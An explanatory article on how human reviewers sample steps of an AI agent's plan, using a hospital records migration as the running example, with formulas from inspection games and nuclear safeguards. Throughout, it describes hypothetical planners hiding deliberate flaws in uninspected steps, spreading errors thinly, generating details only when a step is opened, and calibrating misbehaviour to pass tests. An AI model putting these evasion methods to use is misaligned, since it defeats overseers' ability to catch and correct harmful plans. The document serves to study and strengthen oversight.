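# Accidental and deliberate flaws in AI plans when reviewers choose which steps to inspect

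## Accidental, selected and placed flaws in an AI plan

Plan review is a form of human oversight in which a person examines what an AI system proposes to do before the system does it. Most of these systems are agents, which are large language models (programs that learn from text to produce text) with access to tools, such as a web browser, a database or a command line, that let their output affect the world. An agent often writes a plan before starting a long task. A reviewer can read all of a short plan, but a plan for a large undertaking can have hundreds of steps, so the reviewer has to choose which ones to inspect closely.

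Reviewers usually use their judgement to choose which steps to inspect, looking at whatever seems dangerous or odd. This is probably sensible when mistakes are accidental. It is much less clear how well it works when the position of an error depends on the reviewer's habits, either because those habits shaped the system that wrote the plan or because the system anticipated them.

### Plan trees, and why nobody opens every step

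Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent for a plan to move its patient records from an old computer system to a new one. The top level of the plan is one sentence, "Transfer all records over a weekend without losing data or interrupting care." The next level has eight stages, including a trial run, the switch to the new system and the closing of the old one. Each stage is divided into steps such as "transfer medication lists", and each step contains further detail, such as the tables to copy, the conversion rules, and the commands and their order. This is a plan tree, a summary whose steps a reader can open into more detailed steps. Opening a step means asking to see the detail beneath it and checking that detail. Reading the one-line description does not count, because "transfer medication lists" could describe a step that copies every dose correctly or one that gets every dose wrong.

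*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), which has a model classify tasks by the kind of planning they call for, uses "hierarchical" only for goals that break into subgoals and then into subtasks. This excludes a flat sequence of steps with phase labels added. In a hierarchical plan, or tree, carrying out the lower steps is supposed to amount to carrying out the step above them, so a reviewer may find an error in how a step is divided as well as in any of its parts.

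Some existing software already works this way, or nearly so. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) describes an agent for web tasks that keeps its plan as a tree, so an operator can spot a wrong division into sub-goals at any layer and correct it before execution continues. *Osprey* (2025) presents a framework for particle accelerator control systems that produces the complete plan before the agent calls any tool, so operators can approve, edit or reject single steps before the agent affects the machine. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research interface built at Microsoft in which the user must accept a plan before the agent starts. Each step then appears as a banner, and once the step is complete the interface folds the agent's actions beneath it to avoid crowding the screen. A user who unfolds a banner is opening a step, but after the agent has acted.

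People probably leave most steps folded because checking every step of the hospital's plan in detail would take nearly as much work as writing it, and the hospital used an agent to avoid that work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue" among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. People who must keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and the company was arguing for a feature that replaces the prompts. But according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*,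 which reports on an Anthropic usage study, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. These findings concern approvals of single actions rather than steps in a plan, but people probably have no more patience for checking two hundred steps of database detail.

### Drexler's open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model*, an essay from early 2023, Eric Drexler applied the old practice of reviewing plans before acting on them to advanced AI. He described the usual picture of a dangerous AI as a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans are internal, possibly unreadable and in effect secret. He proposed splitting the work into separate roles. Generative models produce many different plans on request, most of which are discarded. Critics and evaluators that are independent of those models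 compare the plans. Other agents carry out the chosen plan in small increments, while further systems monitor the results and guide revisions. One very capable model could in principle fill several of these roles.

In *Role Architectures*, a follow-up from March 2023, Drexler calls choice "a human function" and has AI systems supply evaluation and explanation. Elsewhere Drexler argued that it is more important that people can understand a proposal than the process that produced it. On this view, the models may exchange messages no human can read while they draft and test a plan, as long as the plan comes with clear explanations that stand up under scrutiny.

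This relies heavily on the scrutiny. A reader who defended the model in the discussion under Drexler's essay conceded that a very ambitious plan, such as one for surgery by microscopic machines, might involve terabytes of instructions, and that humans could not check any of it for correctness, so other AI systems would have to. Drexler has leaned the same way. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025), he has many diverse critics compete to find problems, because any one of them might disrupt a deception that the others had joined. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) points out that in a large human project "no single person understands everything", yet spacecraft reach the Moon. Competing critics surely widen the inspection, but the person who has to choose still inspects only some steps and relies on reports about the others, so the choice of steps remains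 a weak point even if the rest of the scheme works.

### How a flaw comes to be where it is

*Role Architectures* mentions three sources of trouble, and each leaves its own kind of flaw in a plan. Language models "occasionally make serious mistakes". Systems that produce appealing results spread because people like the results, which can do harm "even without intent or planning". A model can also play a deceptive or malicious role, so Drexler wants other systems to devise malign plans as exercises, so that defenders learn to detect them.

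An accidental flaw is an error whose position does not depend on where the reviewer will look. Suppose the hospital's old system stores most doses in milligrams but those of a few drugs in micrograms. The planner overlooks this, and the step "transfer medication lists" treats every number as milligrams, so some patients' records would show a dose a thousand times too high. Accidental flaws are probably more common in the difficult steps, and a reviewer who knows which steps are difficult can inspect those. The flaws are still accidental, because the reviewer's choice of steps did not influence where they occurred.

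A selected flaw survives because training or selection favoured plans that pass review, without any intent to hide it. Suppose the developer of the agent has it draft many such plans, shows them to reviewers and trains it on the drafts they approve. The reviewers always open the steps of the switch-over and almost never those that deal with the archive of former patients, so they reject drafts with a bad switch-over but let through drafts with a bad archive step. After enough rounds the agent writes excellent switch-over steps, but its archive step still drops every scanned letter because the training never penalised that error. Experiments would have to establish how often real training has this effect, but the mechanism requires very few conditions. Even Drexler's advice to prefer plans with clear explanations is a selection rule, and it rewards soundness only at the level of detail that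 reviewers check.

In the same discussion under Drexler's essay, the defender of the scheme argued that selection works in the reviewer's favour. The defender wrote that whenever a model deceives, it leaves a record that humans may later see, and that they stop using the model once they catch it, which creates "enormous optimization pressure in favor of alignment". But this selection removes only the models people catch. Those that stay in use include sound models and models whose errors lie where nobody looked.

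A placed flaw is an error that the planner deliberately puts where it expects no inspection. In the hospital's plan, a step that looks like routine housekeeping creates a temporary account for the transfer and gives it no end date, so whoever holds the password can keep reading patient files after the move. The planner chose that step because it expected the reviewer to spend their time on the switch-over. The definition doesn't depend on the AI system's reason for doing this, which could be a goal of its own or tampering by an outsider.

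A reviewer who opens that step sees an account without an end date. A planner that had forgotten the end date could have written exactly the same line, and so could one whose training had selected for the omission, for instance because earlier reviewers sent back drafts in which the account expired before the transfer had finished, but never drafts in which it did not expire at all. The danger to the patients is the same in both cases, and so is the repair, which changes one step and leaves the rest of the plan alone. Planning software makes such repairs easy. *Plover* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes a planner that can revise a single step, a short run of steps or the whole workflow.

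The three kinds of flaw differ in where they would be if the reviewer had different habits. The forgotten end date would be missing from the same step. The deliberate omission would be in another step that the planner expected the reviewer not to inspect. The selected omission depends on past reviewers' habits, so if today's reviewer changes course, it stays where it is until the next round of training. The step itself doesn't show which kind of flaw it contains, but the difference affects what the reviewer should think of the uninspected steps. One forgotten end date is weak evidence about the rest of the plan, whereas a deliberate omission is good evidence that the planner is hostile and may have planted other flaws.

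Some cases fall between the definitions. A planner might make a mistake by accident, notice it, and leave it in because it expects nobody to look. If the planner corrects the mistakes it expects the reviewer to find and leaves the others, the remaining mistakes will be where the reviewer is unlikely to look. For a reviewer trying to find them, they are then like placed flaws.

### A plan of 200 steps

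To compare ways of reviewing, suppose the hospital's plan has N = 200 steps, counted at the level just below the eight stages, and the reviewer has time to open m = 20 of them. Forty steps look risky from their one-line descriptions, because they touch the records of patients now in treatment or are hard to undo. The other 160 look routine. Even a reviewer who opens only risky-looking steps therefore leaves half of them unopened. The planner wrote the descriptions, so it is safest to assume that it can tell which 40 steps look risky as well as the reviewer can.

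The reviewer does not know the number of flawed steps, k, which may be zero. Counting flaws this way assumes that each flawed step is wrong on its own, which fails if someone spreads a harmful error over so many steps that no single one looks wrong.

The last quantity is q, the chance that the reviewer recognises a flaw on opening the step that contains it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gives reason to set q below 1, which would mean that catching flaws takes more than looking in the right place. In its experiment, 248 people received plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. A language model had written each plan as a numbered tree of up to three levels; three of the plans were sound and three were flawed. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome, and most did, whether or not the plan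 was sound. Depending on the task and the experimental condition, between 75 and 97 percent judged the sound plans correctly, and between 3 and 27 percent judged the flawed ones correctly.

The measure is harsh in places. The flawed plan for the credit card task led to a correct result in 78 percent of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The currency task is a clearer test. Its plan put two transactions in one step, which broke a rule explained in the participants' tutorial. The agent then carried out only one of them, and the task failed whenever participants could not edit the plan. Among those participants, 11 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other distrusted the plan. Most people missed the error even though the plans were short enough that nobody had to choose which steps to read. However, the model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now old, the participants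 were crowd workers, and answering a question about trust is different from looking for an error. A specialist in medical records would surely do better on the hospital's plan, but q = 1 would be a generous assumption even for a specialist. The value of q may also vary with the kind of flaw, since a planner that places a flaw can also word the step carefully.

The detection probability is the chance that a review finds at least one flaw, if the plan has any. It depends on N, m, k and q, and also on how the reviewer picks the m steps and how the flaws came to be where they are. In reviewer-chosen inspection, the reviewer uses judgement to decide which steps to open. In random inspection, a chance device picks the steps, each with a known probability, so a standard sampling formula gives the detection probability. Compared with random inspection at the same N, m, k and q, for which kinds of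 flaw does the reviewer's choice of steps raise the detection probability, and for which does it lower it?

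## What random and reviewer-chosen inspection can guarantee

Random inspection is the easier of the two to analyse, because its detection probability depends on how many steps are flawed but not on which ones. Suppose the reviewer draws the m steps like lottery numbers, so that every set of m steps is equally likely. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The reviewer could draw C(N, m) different sets, and C(N − k, m) of them contain none of the k flawed steps, so the chance of missing every flaw is

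C(N − k, m) / C(N, m).

If one of the hospital's 200 steps is flawed and the reviewer opens 20 at random, the chance of missing the flaw is 180/200, so the reviewer finds it 10 percent of the time. If ten steps are flawed, the chance of missing all of them is 180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191. The first fraction is the chance that one flawed step stays unopened, the second is the chance that another also does, given that the first did, and so on. The product is about 34 percent, so the reviewer opens at least one flawed step about 66 percent of the time.

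To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one flaw, the reviewer has to open 51 steps, about a quarter of the plan, if there are ten flaws, and 190 steps if there is only one. The method is standard in other kinds of inspection. NAPPO's *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual on plant protection, uses the same distribution (the hypergeometric) for small lots and simpler approximations for large ones.

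These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every flaw in the steps they open. If the reviewer recognises each flaw with probability q, the chance of finding the plan's only flaw falls to q × m/N. For several flaws, let X be the number of flawed steps among those opened. The reviewer overlooks all of them with probability (1 − q)^X, so the detection probability is 1 minus the average of (1 − q)^X over all possible draws. With q = 0.5, the reviewer finds an only flaw 5 percent of the time and at least one of ten about 40 percent of the time. Even a reviewer who opened all 200 steps would find an only flaw just half the time.

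The calculation for ten flaws also assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of catching each one. A reviewer who doesn't know that the old system stores some doses in micrograms will overlook the same unit error in all ten steps. The rest of the calculations here set q = 1, which favours the reviewer. For a single flaw, a lower q reduces every detection probability in proportion, as long as q is the same for all steps.

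### Three ways to spend 20 inspections

A reviewer with some experience should be able to catch more than 10 percent of accidental flaws. Suppose that 80 percent of them are in the 40 risky-looking steps, spread evenly, and the other 20 percent are in the 160 routine ones. The 80 percent figure is assumed, since only experiments can establish how well real auditors choose. The table compares three policies when the plan has exactly one flaw.

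| Steps the reviewer opens | Chance of finding an accidental flaw | Chance of finding a flaw placed in a routine step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of the risky-looking steps | 40% | 0% |
| 20 steps at random from all 200 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 risky-looking steps and 10 random routine steps | 21% | 6% |

A reviewer who opens only risky-looking steps sees half of them. Since 80 percent of accidental flaws are in those steps, the reviewer has a 40 percent chance of opening the step with the flaw. A reviewer who divides the inspections equally between risky-looking and routine steps sees a quarter of the first group and a sixteenth of the second, which lowers the chance to a little over 21 percent. If earlier reviewers always opened the risky-looking steps, a selected flaw is probably in a routine one, and a reviewer with the same habit will miss it too.

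Dividing the inspections equally between routine and risky-looking steps gives up more detection of accidental flaws than it gains in detection of placed ones. Starting from the equal division, each inspection that the reviewer moves from a routine step to a risky-looking one raises the chance of finding an accidental flaw by about 1.9 percentage points and lowers the chance of finding a placed one by about 0.6. A reviewer who considers the two equally harmful should therefore inspect only risky-looking steps unless they think a placed flaw is more than three times as likely as an accidental one, which few reviewers would think about an ordinary planning agent.

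This is a reasonable argument for relying on judgement, but it assumes that the likelihood of a placed flaw is fixed. A hostile planner that knows nobody will open the 160 routine steps can place flaws in them without risk, so the policy may make placed flaws more likely. The planner will also probably choose a more harmful flaw than chance would produce.

### The limit for a single placed flaw

Suppose the planner knows the reviewer's policy, including any probabilities in it, but not which steps the reviewer will open this time. Let p_i be the probability that the reviewer opens step i. The reviewer opens m of the N steps in every review, so the probabilities p_1 to p_N add up to m and their average is m/N. At least one step therefore has a probability of m/N or less. If the planner puts its flaw there, the reviewer detects it with probability at most m/N.

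Uniform random choice reaches this limit because it gives every step the same probability, m/N, of being inspected, so the planner can't lower that probability by choosing where to place a flaw. For the hospital, the best guaranteed chance of inspecting the step with one placed flaw is therefore 10 percent. The reviewer who divides the inspections equally between risky-looking and routine steps can guarantee only 6 percent.

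The planner can also keep the reviewer to this limit without knowing how the reviewer chooses steps. If the planner puts the flaw in a random step, any 20 steps the reviewer picks have a 10 percent chance of including it, however expert the reviewer is. If it puts ten flaws in random steps, the chance of inspecting at least one flawed step is 66 percent for every reviewer.

With several flaws, giving each step the same chance of inspection is not enough. A reviewer might divide the plan into ten blocks of 20 steps and inspect one block at random. Each step then has a 10 percent chance of inspection, but if a planner puts all ten flaws in one block, the chance of detecting any of them is also just 10 percent. Drawing the 20 steps separately from the whole plan raises the chance of detection back to 66 percent.

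The proof assumes that an opened step gives no clue about the unopened ones. This is often false, since a later step may mention an account that an earlier step should have closed. Cross-examination is meant to exploit such connections by comparing answers about different steps.

### When some steps can do more harm than others

So far every placed flaw has counted the same, but a reviewer usually cares more about a flaw that can kill a patient than about one that loses a letter. Suppose a flaw in step i would do harm h_i if nobody found it. A planner that maximizes expected harm places its flaw in the step where (1 − p_i) × h_i is largest.

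The reviewer's best response is to make this quantity equal for all the steps worth inspecting. If one of them offered the planner more expected harm than the others, the reviewer could move some probability to it. The result is

p_i = 1 − v/h_i for steps with h_i above v, and p_i = 0 for the rest,

where the reviewer sets v so that the probabilities add up to m. The number v is then the greatest expected harm the planner can achieve.

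Suppose a flaw in a risky-looking step does 1.5 times the harm of a flaw in a routine one. The formula gives each risky-looking step a 36 percent chance of inspection and each routine step less than 4 percent, so on average about 14 of the 20 inspections go to risky-looking steps. The greatest expected harm is then 0.96 times the harm of a routine flaw, compared with 1.35 times under uniform random choice. If flaws in risky-looking steps do at least twice the harm, all 20 inspections go to those steps. At ten times the harm, a planner facing that policy would still choose a risky-looking step, despite a 50 percent chance of discovery, because a flaw in a routine step would do so much less harm.

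A reviewer can therefore be right to concentrate on dangerous steps even when the planner is hostile. But the reviewer has to choose at random among those steps and judge danger by the harm a flaw could do, which may have little to do with how often mistakes occur. The reviewer also needs a measure of harm that the planner doesn't control. In the hospital's plan, the step that created an account with no end date looked like housekeeping. The access rights a step uses are probably a better guide to harm than its description, because the computer system can enforce them.

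### Inspection games and square-root sampling

The calculation for a planner that knows the policy belongs to a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys its uses in disarmament, auditing and environmental surveillance. In these models, an inspector has a limited number of inspections, and an inspectee can manipulate data to conceal an illegal action. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes such games from quality control and the prevention of random accidents, where no adversary acts strategically, and the same distinction separates deliberately placed flaws from accidental ones.

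One of these games resembles reviewing a plan that the agent writes step by step. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), an inspector spreads m inspections over n periods. The inspectee sees each inspection as it happens and can wait for a good moment to break the rules. If the inspectee intends one violation and pays no extra penalty when caught, the general formula gives a detection probability of m/n, the same limit as before. The inspector achieves this by inspecting each period with a probability equal to the inspections left divided by the periods left. The hospital's reviewer would open the first step with probability 20/200. If 15 inspections remained after 100 steps, the reviewer would open the next step with probability 15/100.

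Watching the reviewer therefore gives the planner no advantage, provided that it must finish each step before learning whether the reviewer will inspect it. The reviewer doesn't need to guess the planner's aims either, because von Stengel proved that the best inspection probabilities don't depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or what each is worth. He also studied a version in which a discovered violation hurts both sides and the inspector commits to a random schedule in advance. In that version, the inspectee obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. Announcing the probabilities helps the inspector, but letting the inspectee see that no inspections remain is a mistake.

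A well-known result on airport security, from *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009), makes a very different assumption about the opponent. The population contains one wrongdoer, and the authorities know the exact probability w_i that each person i is the wrongdoer. Screeners draw person i with probability s_i and keep drawing until they find the wrongdoer, possibly screening the same innocent person many times. The average number of screenings is the sum of w_i/s_i over the whole population.

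If screeners choose people in proportion to suspicion, every term of that sum equals 1, so the average is N, the same as if they ignored suspicion altogether. They waste effort repeatedly screening the same suspicious but innocent people. The best rule is to screen in proportion to the square root of suspicion. In an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, a traveller nine times as likely as average to be a terrorist would be screened three times as often.

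In the hospital's plan, each risky-looking step is 16 times as likely as a routine one to contain the accidental flaw, so the square-root rule gives it four times the attention. Because there are four times as many routine steps, the two groups receive equal shares, as in the policy of inspecting ten risky-looking and ten routine steps. The reviewer would find the flaw after 128 inspections on average, compared with 200 if steps were chosen either uniformly or in proportion to suspicion.

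But this is not a reason for the hospital's reviewer to divide the inspections equally. The square-root rule is best only if the reviewer keeps no record of the steps already opened. A reviewer with a list can open the 40 risky-looking steps first and then the routine ones, each once, and find the accidental flaw after about 40 inspections on average. The rule also assumes that the wrongdoer does not react to the screening. Press recommends broad sampling because repeated screening is wasteful, not because an opponent might exploit the gaps, so his result should not be cited as a defence against placed flaws.

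### A low rate of flaws and a single fatal flaw

Suppose the reviewer inspects 20 random steps and finds no flaws. The probability of this result would be less than 5 percent if 27 steps were flawed, and slightly more than 5 percent if 26 were. The reviewer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that at most 26 steps, or 13 percent of the plan, are flawed.

This is useful if each flaw is minor, such as a scanned letter that loses a page, because the total harm then depends on how many there are. But if one flaw could give a stranger permanent access to patient files, the reviewer wants to know that there are none. A clean sample of 20 is weak evidence for that, because it would occur 90 percent of the time even if the plan contained one such flaw. A reviewer who initially thought a single flaw as likely as none should lower the probability of a flaw only from 50 percent to about 47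 percent after a clean sample.

A similar problem arises in safety testing. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and, if it passes them all, uses it 10,000 times. The company initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning in this example that it wants to write code with security holes. If a misaligned assistant wrote such code in a fixed 1 percent of tasks, passing all 1,000 tests would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

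The calculation changes if the assistant can choose how often to misbehave. Suppose it cannot tell tests from real use and values only the holes it introduces after release. Its best strategy is then to misbehave in about one task in 1,000. It has about a 37 percent chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it introduces about ten holes. The tests have reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. That may be acceptable if the holes are minor, but a 37 percent chance of passing is terrible if one hole is enough for a disaster. Kovařík and colleagues offer these models as simple illustrations, but the models show why many tests can limit the rate of misbehaviour without ruling it out.

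### Repeated plans and a plan that runs only once

A small chance of detecting a flaw in any one plan adds up over many plans. Suppose an agent writes plans of 200 steps and plants one flaw in each, and the reviewer inspects 20 random steps per plan. Over 22 plans, the reviewer has about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.9^22) of catching at least one flaw. If the reviewer recognises only half of the flaws they inspect, reaching 90 percent takes 45 plans. A developer that retires the agent after the first discovery would therefore probably stop one that keeps planting flaws.

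On average, though, nine flawed plans would go ahead before the first discovery. This is tolerable if the hospital can repair the damage, and the discovery would give it a reason to re-examine the earlier plans. But if the first plan does something irreversible, such as permanently deleting the old records, the reviewer has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw before the deletion, and later reviews cannot raise that chance.

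A long clean record doesn't help much either. A planner that places a flaw in only one of the 22 plans faces a 10 percent risk of being caught across the series, and if it can recognise the irreversible plan, it can behave perfectly in the other 21. Kovařík and colleagues describe the same problem in testing. If an AI system expects real use to come with unmistakable signs, its best strategy can be to behave well whenever it sees none, in which case more tests don't raise the chance of catching it. The reviewer would learn more from earlier plans if the planner couldn't tell whether they were harmless rehearsals, but a plan to erase a hospital's archive is hard to disguise as routine work.

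For a plan of this kind, the reviewer has to inspect far more steps or reduce the harm that a missed flaw can do. Inspecting 100 random steps would still have only a 50 percent chance of finding a single deliberately placed flaw. Keeping a copy of the old records for a year would probably protect the patients better than another 80 inspections, because the plan could then be reversed.

### What has to be true for the guarantee to hold

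The 10 percent guarantee holds only if the planner cannot predict which steps will be drawn, though it may know the probabilities. This condition is easy to break in practice. If a reviewer picks steps by feel instead of using a chance device, a system trained on thousands of such reviews could learn the pattern. An agent with access to the computer that makes the draw might read the result, so the reviewer should use a device the agent cannot access.

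The planner must also finalize the details of every step before the reviewer chooses which steps to inspect. Many language-model systems could easily write the details only on request. For example, when the reviewer clicks on "transfer medication lists", the agent produces the tables, conversion rules and commands, and the click signals that a person will read them. If the agent writes something different for the unopened steps, or writes nothing for them until execution, the inspection has tested only what it wrote for the reviewer. The proof then fails completely, because the planner can choose where to put the flaw after the reviewer has revealed which steps are under inspection.

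To prevent this, the software can save the whole plan tree, down to the commands, before the draw. It can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of each step, a short code that stops matching if anyone changes the text. The system that carries out the plan must then run the saved version. The accelerator framework Osprey does part of this by completing its plan before the agent calls any tool.

Finally, the reviewer must be able to recognise the flaw in an opened step. Avenhaus and Canty (1996), in *Compliance Quantified*, describe attributes sampling, the kind of inspection that the simple formula fits, as a search for differences "as manifest as those distinguishing lads from lasses". A missing end date on an account is that obvious, at least to a reviewer who checks for one. If the planner can make each flaw too small to recognise on its own, the reviewer may draw a flawed step at random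 and see nothing wrong with it. Kovařík and colleagues include such behaviour in one of their models as an action that serves the AI's aims with no risk of detection. A misaligned AI in that model never has a reason to comply honestly, because this action looks the same to the evaluator and serves the AI's aims better.

### The solver-auditor model and hidden random review

A reviewer may also stop looking, because after months of sound plans, opening 20 steps of each can seem like a waste of time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this problem with two AI systems. A solver produces an answer, and an auditor decides whether to send it for a more thorough check. The solver is rewarded for a persuasive wrong answer and penalised if the auditor exposes it. Because training rewards and penalties can make a behaviour more or less frequent without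 any intent, the paper's model covers flaws that training selects for as well as flaws placed deliberately.

Let a be the probability of an audit, L the solver's loss when an audit exposes a wrong answer, and T its gain from giving one. Training favours sound answers if a × L is greater than T. With an audit probability of 10 percent, the loss must be more than ten times the gain. The auditor gains reward for catching a wrong answer and loses reward for each audit and each false alarm. If almost every answer is sound, auditing loses more reward than it gains, so the auditor stops, and the solver again gains by giving wrong answers. In the basic model's only equilibrium, both sides randomise, so the solver is sometimes wrong and the auditor sometimes audits.

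Suppose the auditor gains 10 for a catch and loses 1 for an audit and 2 for a false alarm. It is indifferent about whether to audit when 75 percent of answers are sound. If the solver's gain is 1 and its loss is 10, the solver is indifferent at an audit rate of 10 percent. Doubling the loss to 20 halves the audit rate to 5 percent, but the proportion of sound answers stays at 75 percent because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. A heavier penalty mainly lets the auditor audit less often. Real training may not settle at these values, since Agarwal and colleagues note that the equilibrium is generally unstable.

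They also ran an experiment in which two copies of a small coding model acted as solver and auditor. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. Under one fixed set of rewards, the solver became more competent and the auditor then almost stopped objecting. At a check midway through training, the auditor declined to object 99.7 percent of the time. The share of problems on which the solver gave a wrong program stayed near 60 percent under the fixed rewards, but fell from 62 to 29 percent when a controller kept adjusting the rewards.

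This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run per method, and part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer difficult problems. On a separate set of programming problems, it declined so often that it scored lower overall than the untrained model on the researchers' scale of values.

When checking every answer is impractical, the paper proposes combining an auditor's judgement with random inspection. A judge, which may be a person, checks every answer the auditor flags and checks each unflagged answer with a fixed probability ρ. The system makes this random choice only after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, and hides it from both the solver and the auditor. Every submitted answer therefore has at least probability ρ of reaching the judge, even if the auditor is lazy or colluding with the solver. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer,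 both the solver and the auditor can lose reward.

In the hospital's plan, an auditor might flag ten steps, and the reviewer would inspect those and ten of the other 190 at random. Each unflagged step then has a 5.3 percent chance of inspection, compared with 10 percent if the reviewer chose all 20 at random. The lower chance is acceptable if the flags are good at locating accidental flaws.

The random inspections also let the reviewer estimate how many flaws the auditor missed. Suppose three of the ten flagged steps and one of the ten random steps are flawed. Each random step represents 19 unflagged steps, so the estimate for the whole plan is 3 + 19 = 22 flawed steps. Each flaw found among the random steps changes the estimate by 19, so the estimate is very imprecise for one plan and becomes useful only over many. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against recording unchecked answers as correct,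 which would be an easy mistake to make with the 180 uninspected steps.

In the paper's main coding experiments, automatic tests checked the solver's programs, so the results don't show how well hidden random review works when checking takes a lot of work. The procedure works as a deterrent only if the loss from exposure is large enough relative to the gain and the judge condemns wrong answers more often than sound ones. If the auditor mostly flags sound answers and the judge makes mistakes, the procedure could penalise sound answers more than wrong ones.

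## Flaws spread thinly over many steps

The guarantees for random inspection depend on a flawed step looking wrong when the reviewer opens it. But a harmful error can be spread over many steps. Suppose each of the 200 steps in the hospital's plan really needs 10 hours of staff time, for a total of 2,000, and the plan allows only 1,800. The hospital rosters too few people, and the transfer is still running when the clinics open on Monday. The shortfall could arise because 20 steps allow no staff time, or because all 200 steps are one hour short. In the second case, every step the reviewer opens is flawed, but an estimate of nine hours instead of ten looks like an ordinary difference of opinion.

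Thin spreading means dividing a harmful error over many steps so that no single step looks wrong. It can also happen by accident, when a planner slightly overestimates how fast the staff work. Selection can also cause it, when reviewers reject drafts with an obviously understaffed step but otherwise prefer the cheaper plan.

### Recognition curves and the worst spread

Spreading an error over more steps makes it likelier that the reviewer opens a flawed step and less likely that the reviewer recognises the flaw. Let T be the smallest total error that would do serious harm, and let k be the number of flawed steps, so that each contains an error of size s = T/k. The chance of recognising a flaw, until now a fixed number q, becomes a recognition curve q(s) that rises with the size of the flaw. One random inspection finds a flaw with probability k/N × q(s), so the detection probability over m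 inspections is about

1 − (1 − k × q(T/k) / N)^m.

The true figure is slightly higher, because the reviewer never opens the same step twice.

Since k equals T/s, detection depends on the ratio q(s)/s, the chance of recognition per unit of error, and is least likely at the flaw size where this ratio is smallest. If q(s) rose in exact proportion to size, spreading the error would make almost no difference. If q(s) stays near zero for small flaws, spreading the error thinly lowers detection. Once q(s) levels off, larger flaws are no easier to recognise and there are fewer of them to find, so concentrating the error lowers detection.

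The lowest point can also lie between the two extremes. Suppose the reviewer chooses 20 steps at random and has time to check four carefully and 16 quickly. In a careful check, the reviewer works out the hours from the step's commands and recognises any shortfall of an hour or more. In a quick check, the reviewer recognises only a shortfall of five hours or more.

| Hours missing from each flawed step | Flawed steps | Checks that can recognise the flaw | Detection probability |
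|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | all 20 | 89% |
| 5 | 40 | all 20 | 99% |
| 4 | 50 | 4 careful checks | 69% |
| 2 | 100 | 4 careful checks | 94% |
| 1 | 200 | 4 careful checks | 100% |

A reviewer who calculated only the first and last rows would believe the review catches the error at least 89 percent of the time. The true worst case is 69 percent, at a size just below what a quick check can detect.

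A hostile planner can spread flaws across steps in whatever way suits it best, as in the inspection games that Avenhaus and colleagues survey. The reviewer therefore has to calculate the detection probability for every possible spread and plan for the lowest.

### Gross, partial and bias defects

Nuclear safeguards inspectors, who check declared quantities of material against their own measurements, have worked on this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes three levels of defect in its glossary. An item with a gross defect is missing all or most of the declared material. An item with a partial defect still contains some fraction of it, and an item with a bias defect is missing only a small fraction. In the hospital's plan, a step with no staff time has a gross defect, and a step that is one hour short has a bias defect.

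The glossary's basic formula for the number of items to inspect assumes negligible measurement error, which amounts to setting q = 1. Where the error is larger, the glossary says inspectors should divide the sample among methods suited to gross, partial and bias defects.

Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification*, examined sampling plans that combine three instruments of different precision. They observed that the two extremes sometimes, but not always, give the lowest or highest detection probability. In their example, detection was least likely just below the threshold of the middle instrument.

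If each instrument detects every defect above its threshold and none below it, the inspector needs to check only the sizes just below each threshold and the largest possible size. This is because, between two thresholds, larger defects only mean fewer defective items, so detection becomes less likely until the defects are large enough for the next instrument. For the hospital, the sizes to check are four hours and ten hours.

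The flaws need not all be the same size. Joyce and colleagues found uneven spreads harder to handle with formulas and easier to simulate. For the hospital's reviewer, the result is mildly reassuring because no mixture of sizes brings the chance of detection below 69 percent. If two steps lacked all ten hours and 45 lacked four, for example, the chance would be 71 percent. The order of the checks doesn't matter. Joyce and colleagues proved this for two instruments, correcting an earlier calculation.

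Real recognition curves are rarely so abrupt. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion* compares abrupt steps with gradual normal and logistic curves, and fits curves to an instrument's measured performance. Joyce and colleagues consider the logistic curve the most realistic, and note that recognition can depend on the inspector's judgement. Whether a person reading a plan recognises a flaw surely depends on judgement too.

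A developer could measure a reviewer's curve by giving them practice plans with known errors of different sizes. *NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) describes a requirement that inspections of critical aerospace hardware have a 90 percent chance of detecting a flaw, shown with 95 percent confidence. A reviewer who found all 29 known errors of one size would meet this requirement for errors of that size, because someone with a 90 percent chance of finding each error would find all 29 less than 5 percent of the time.

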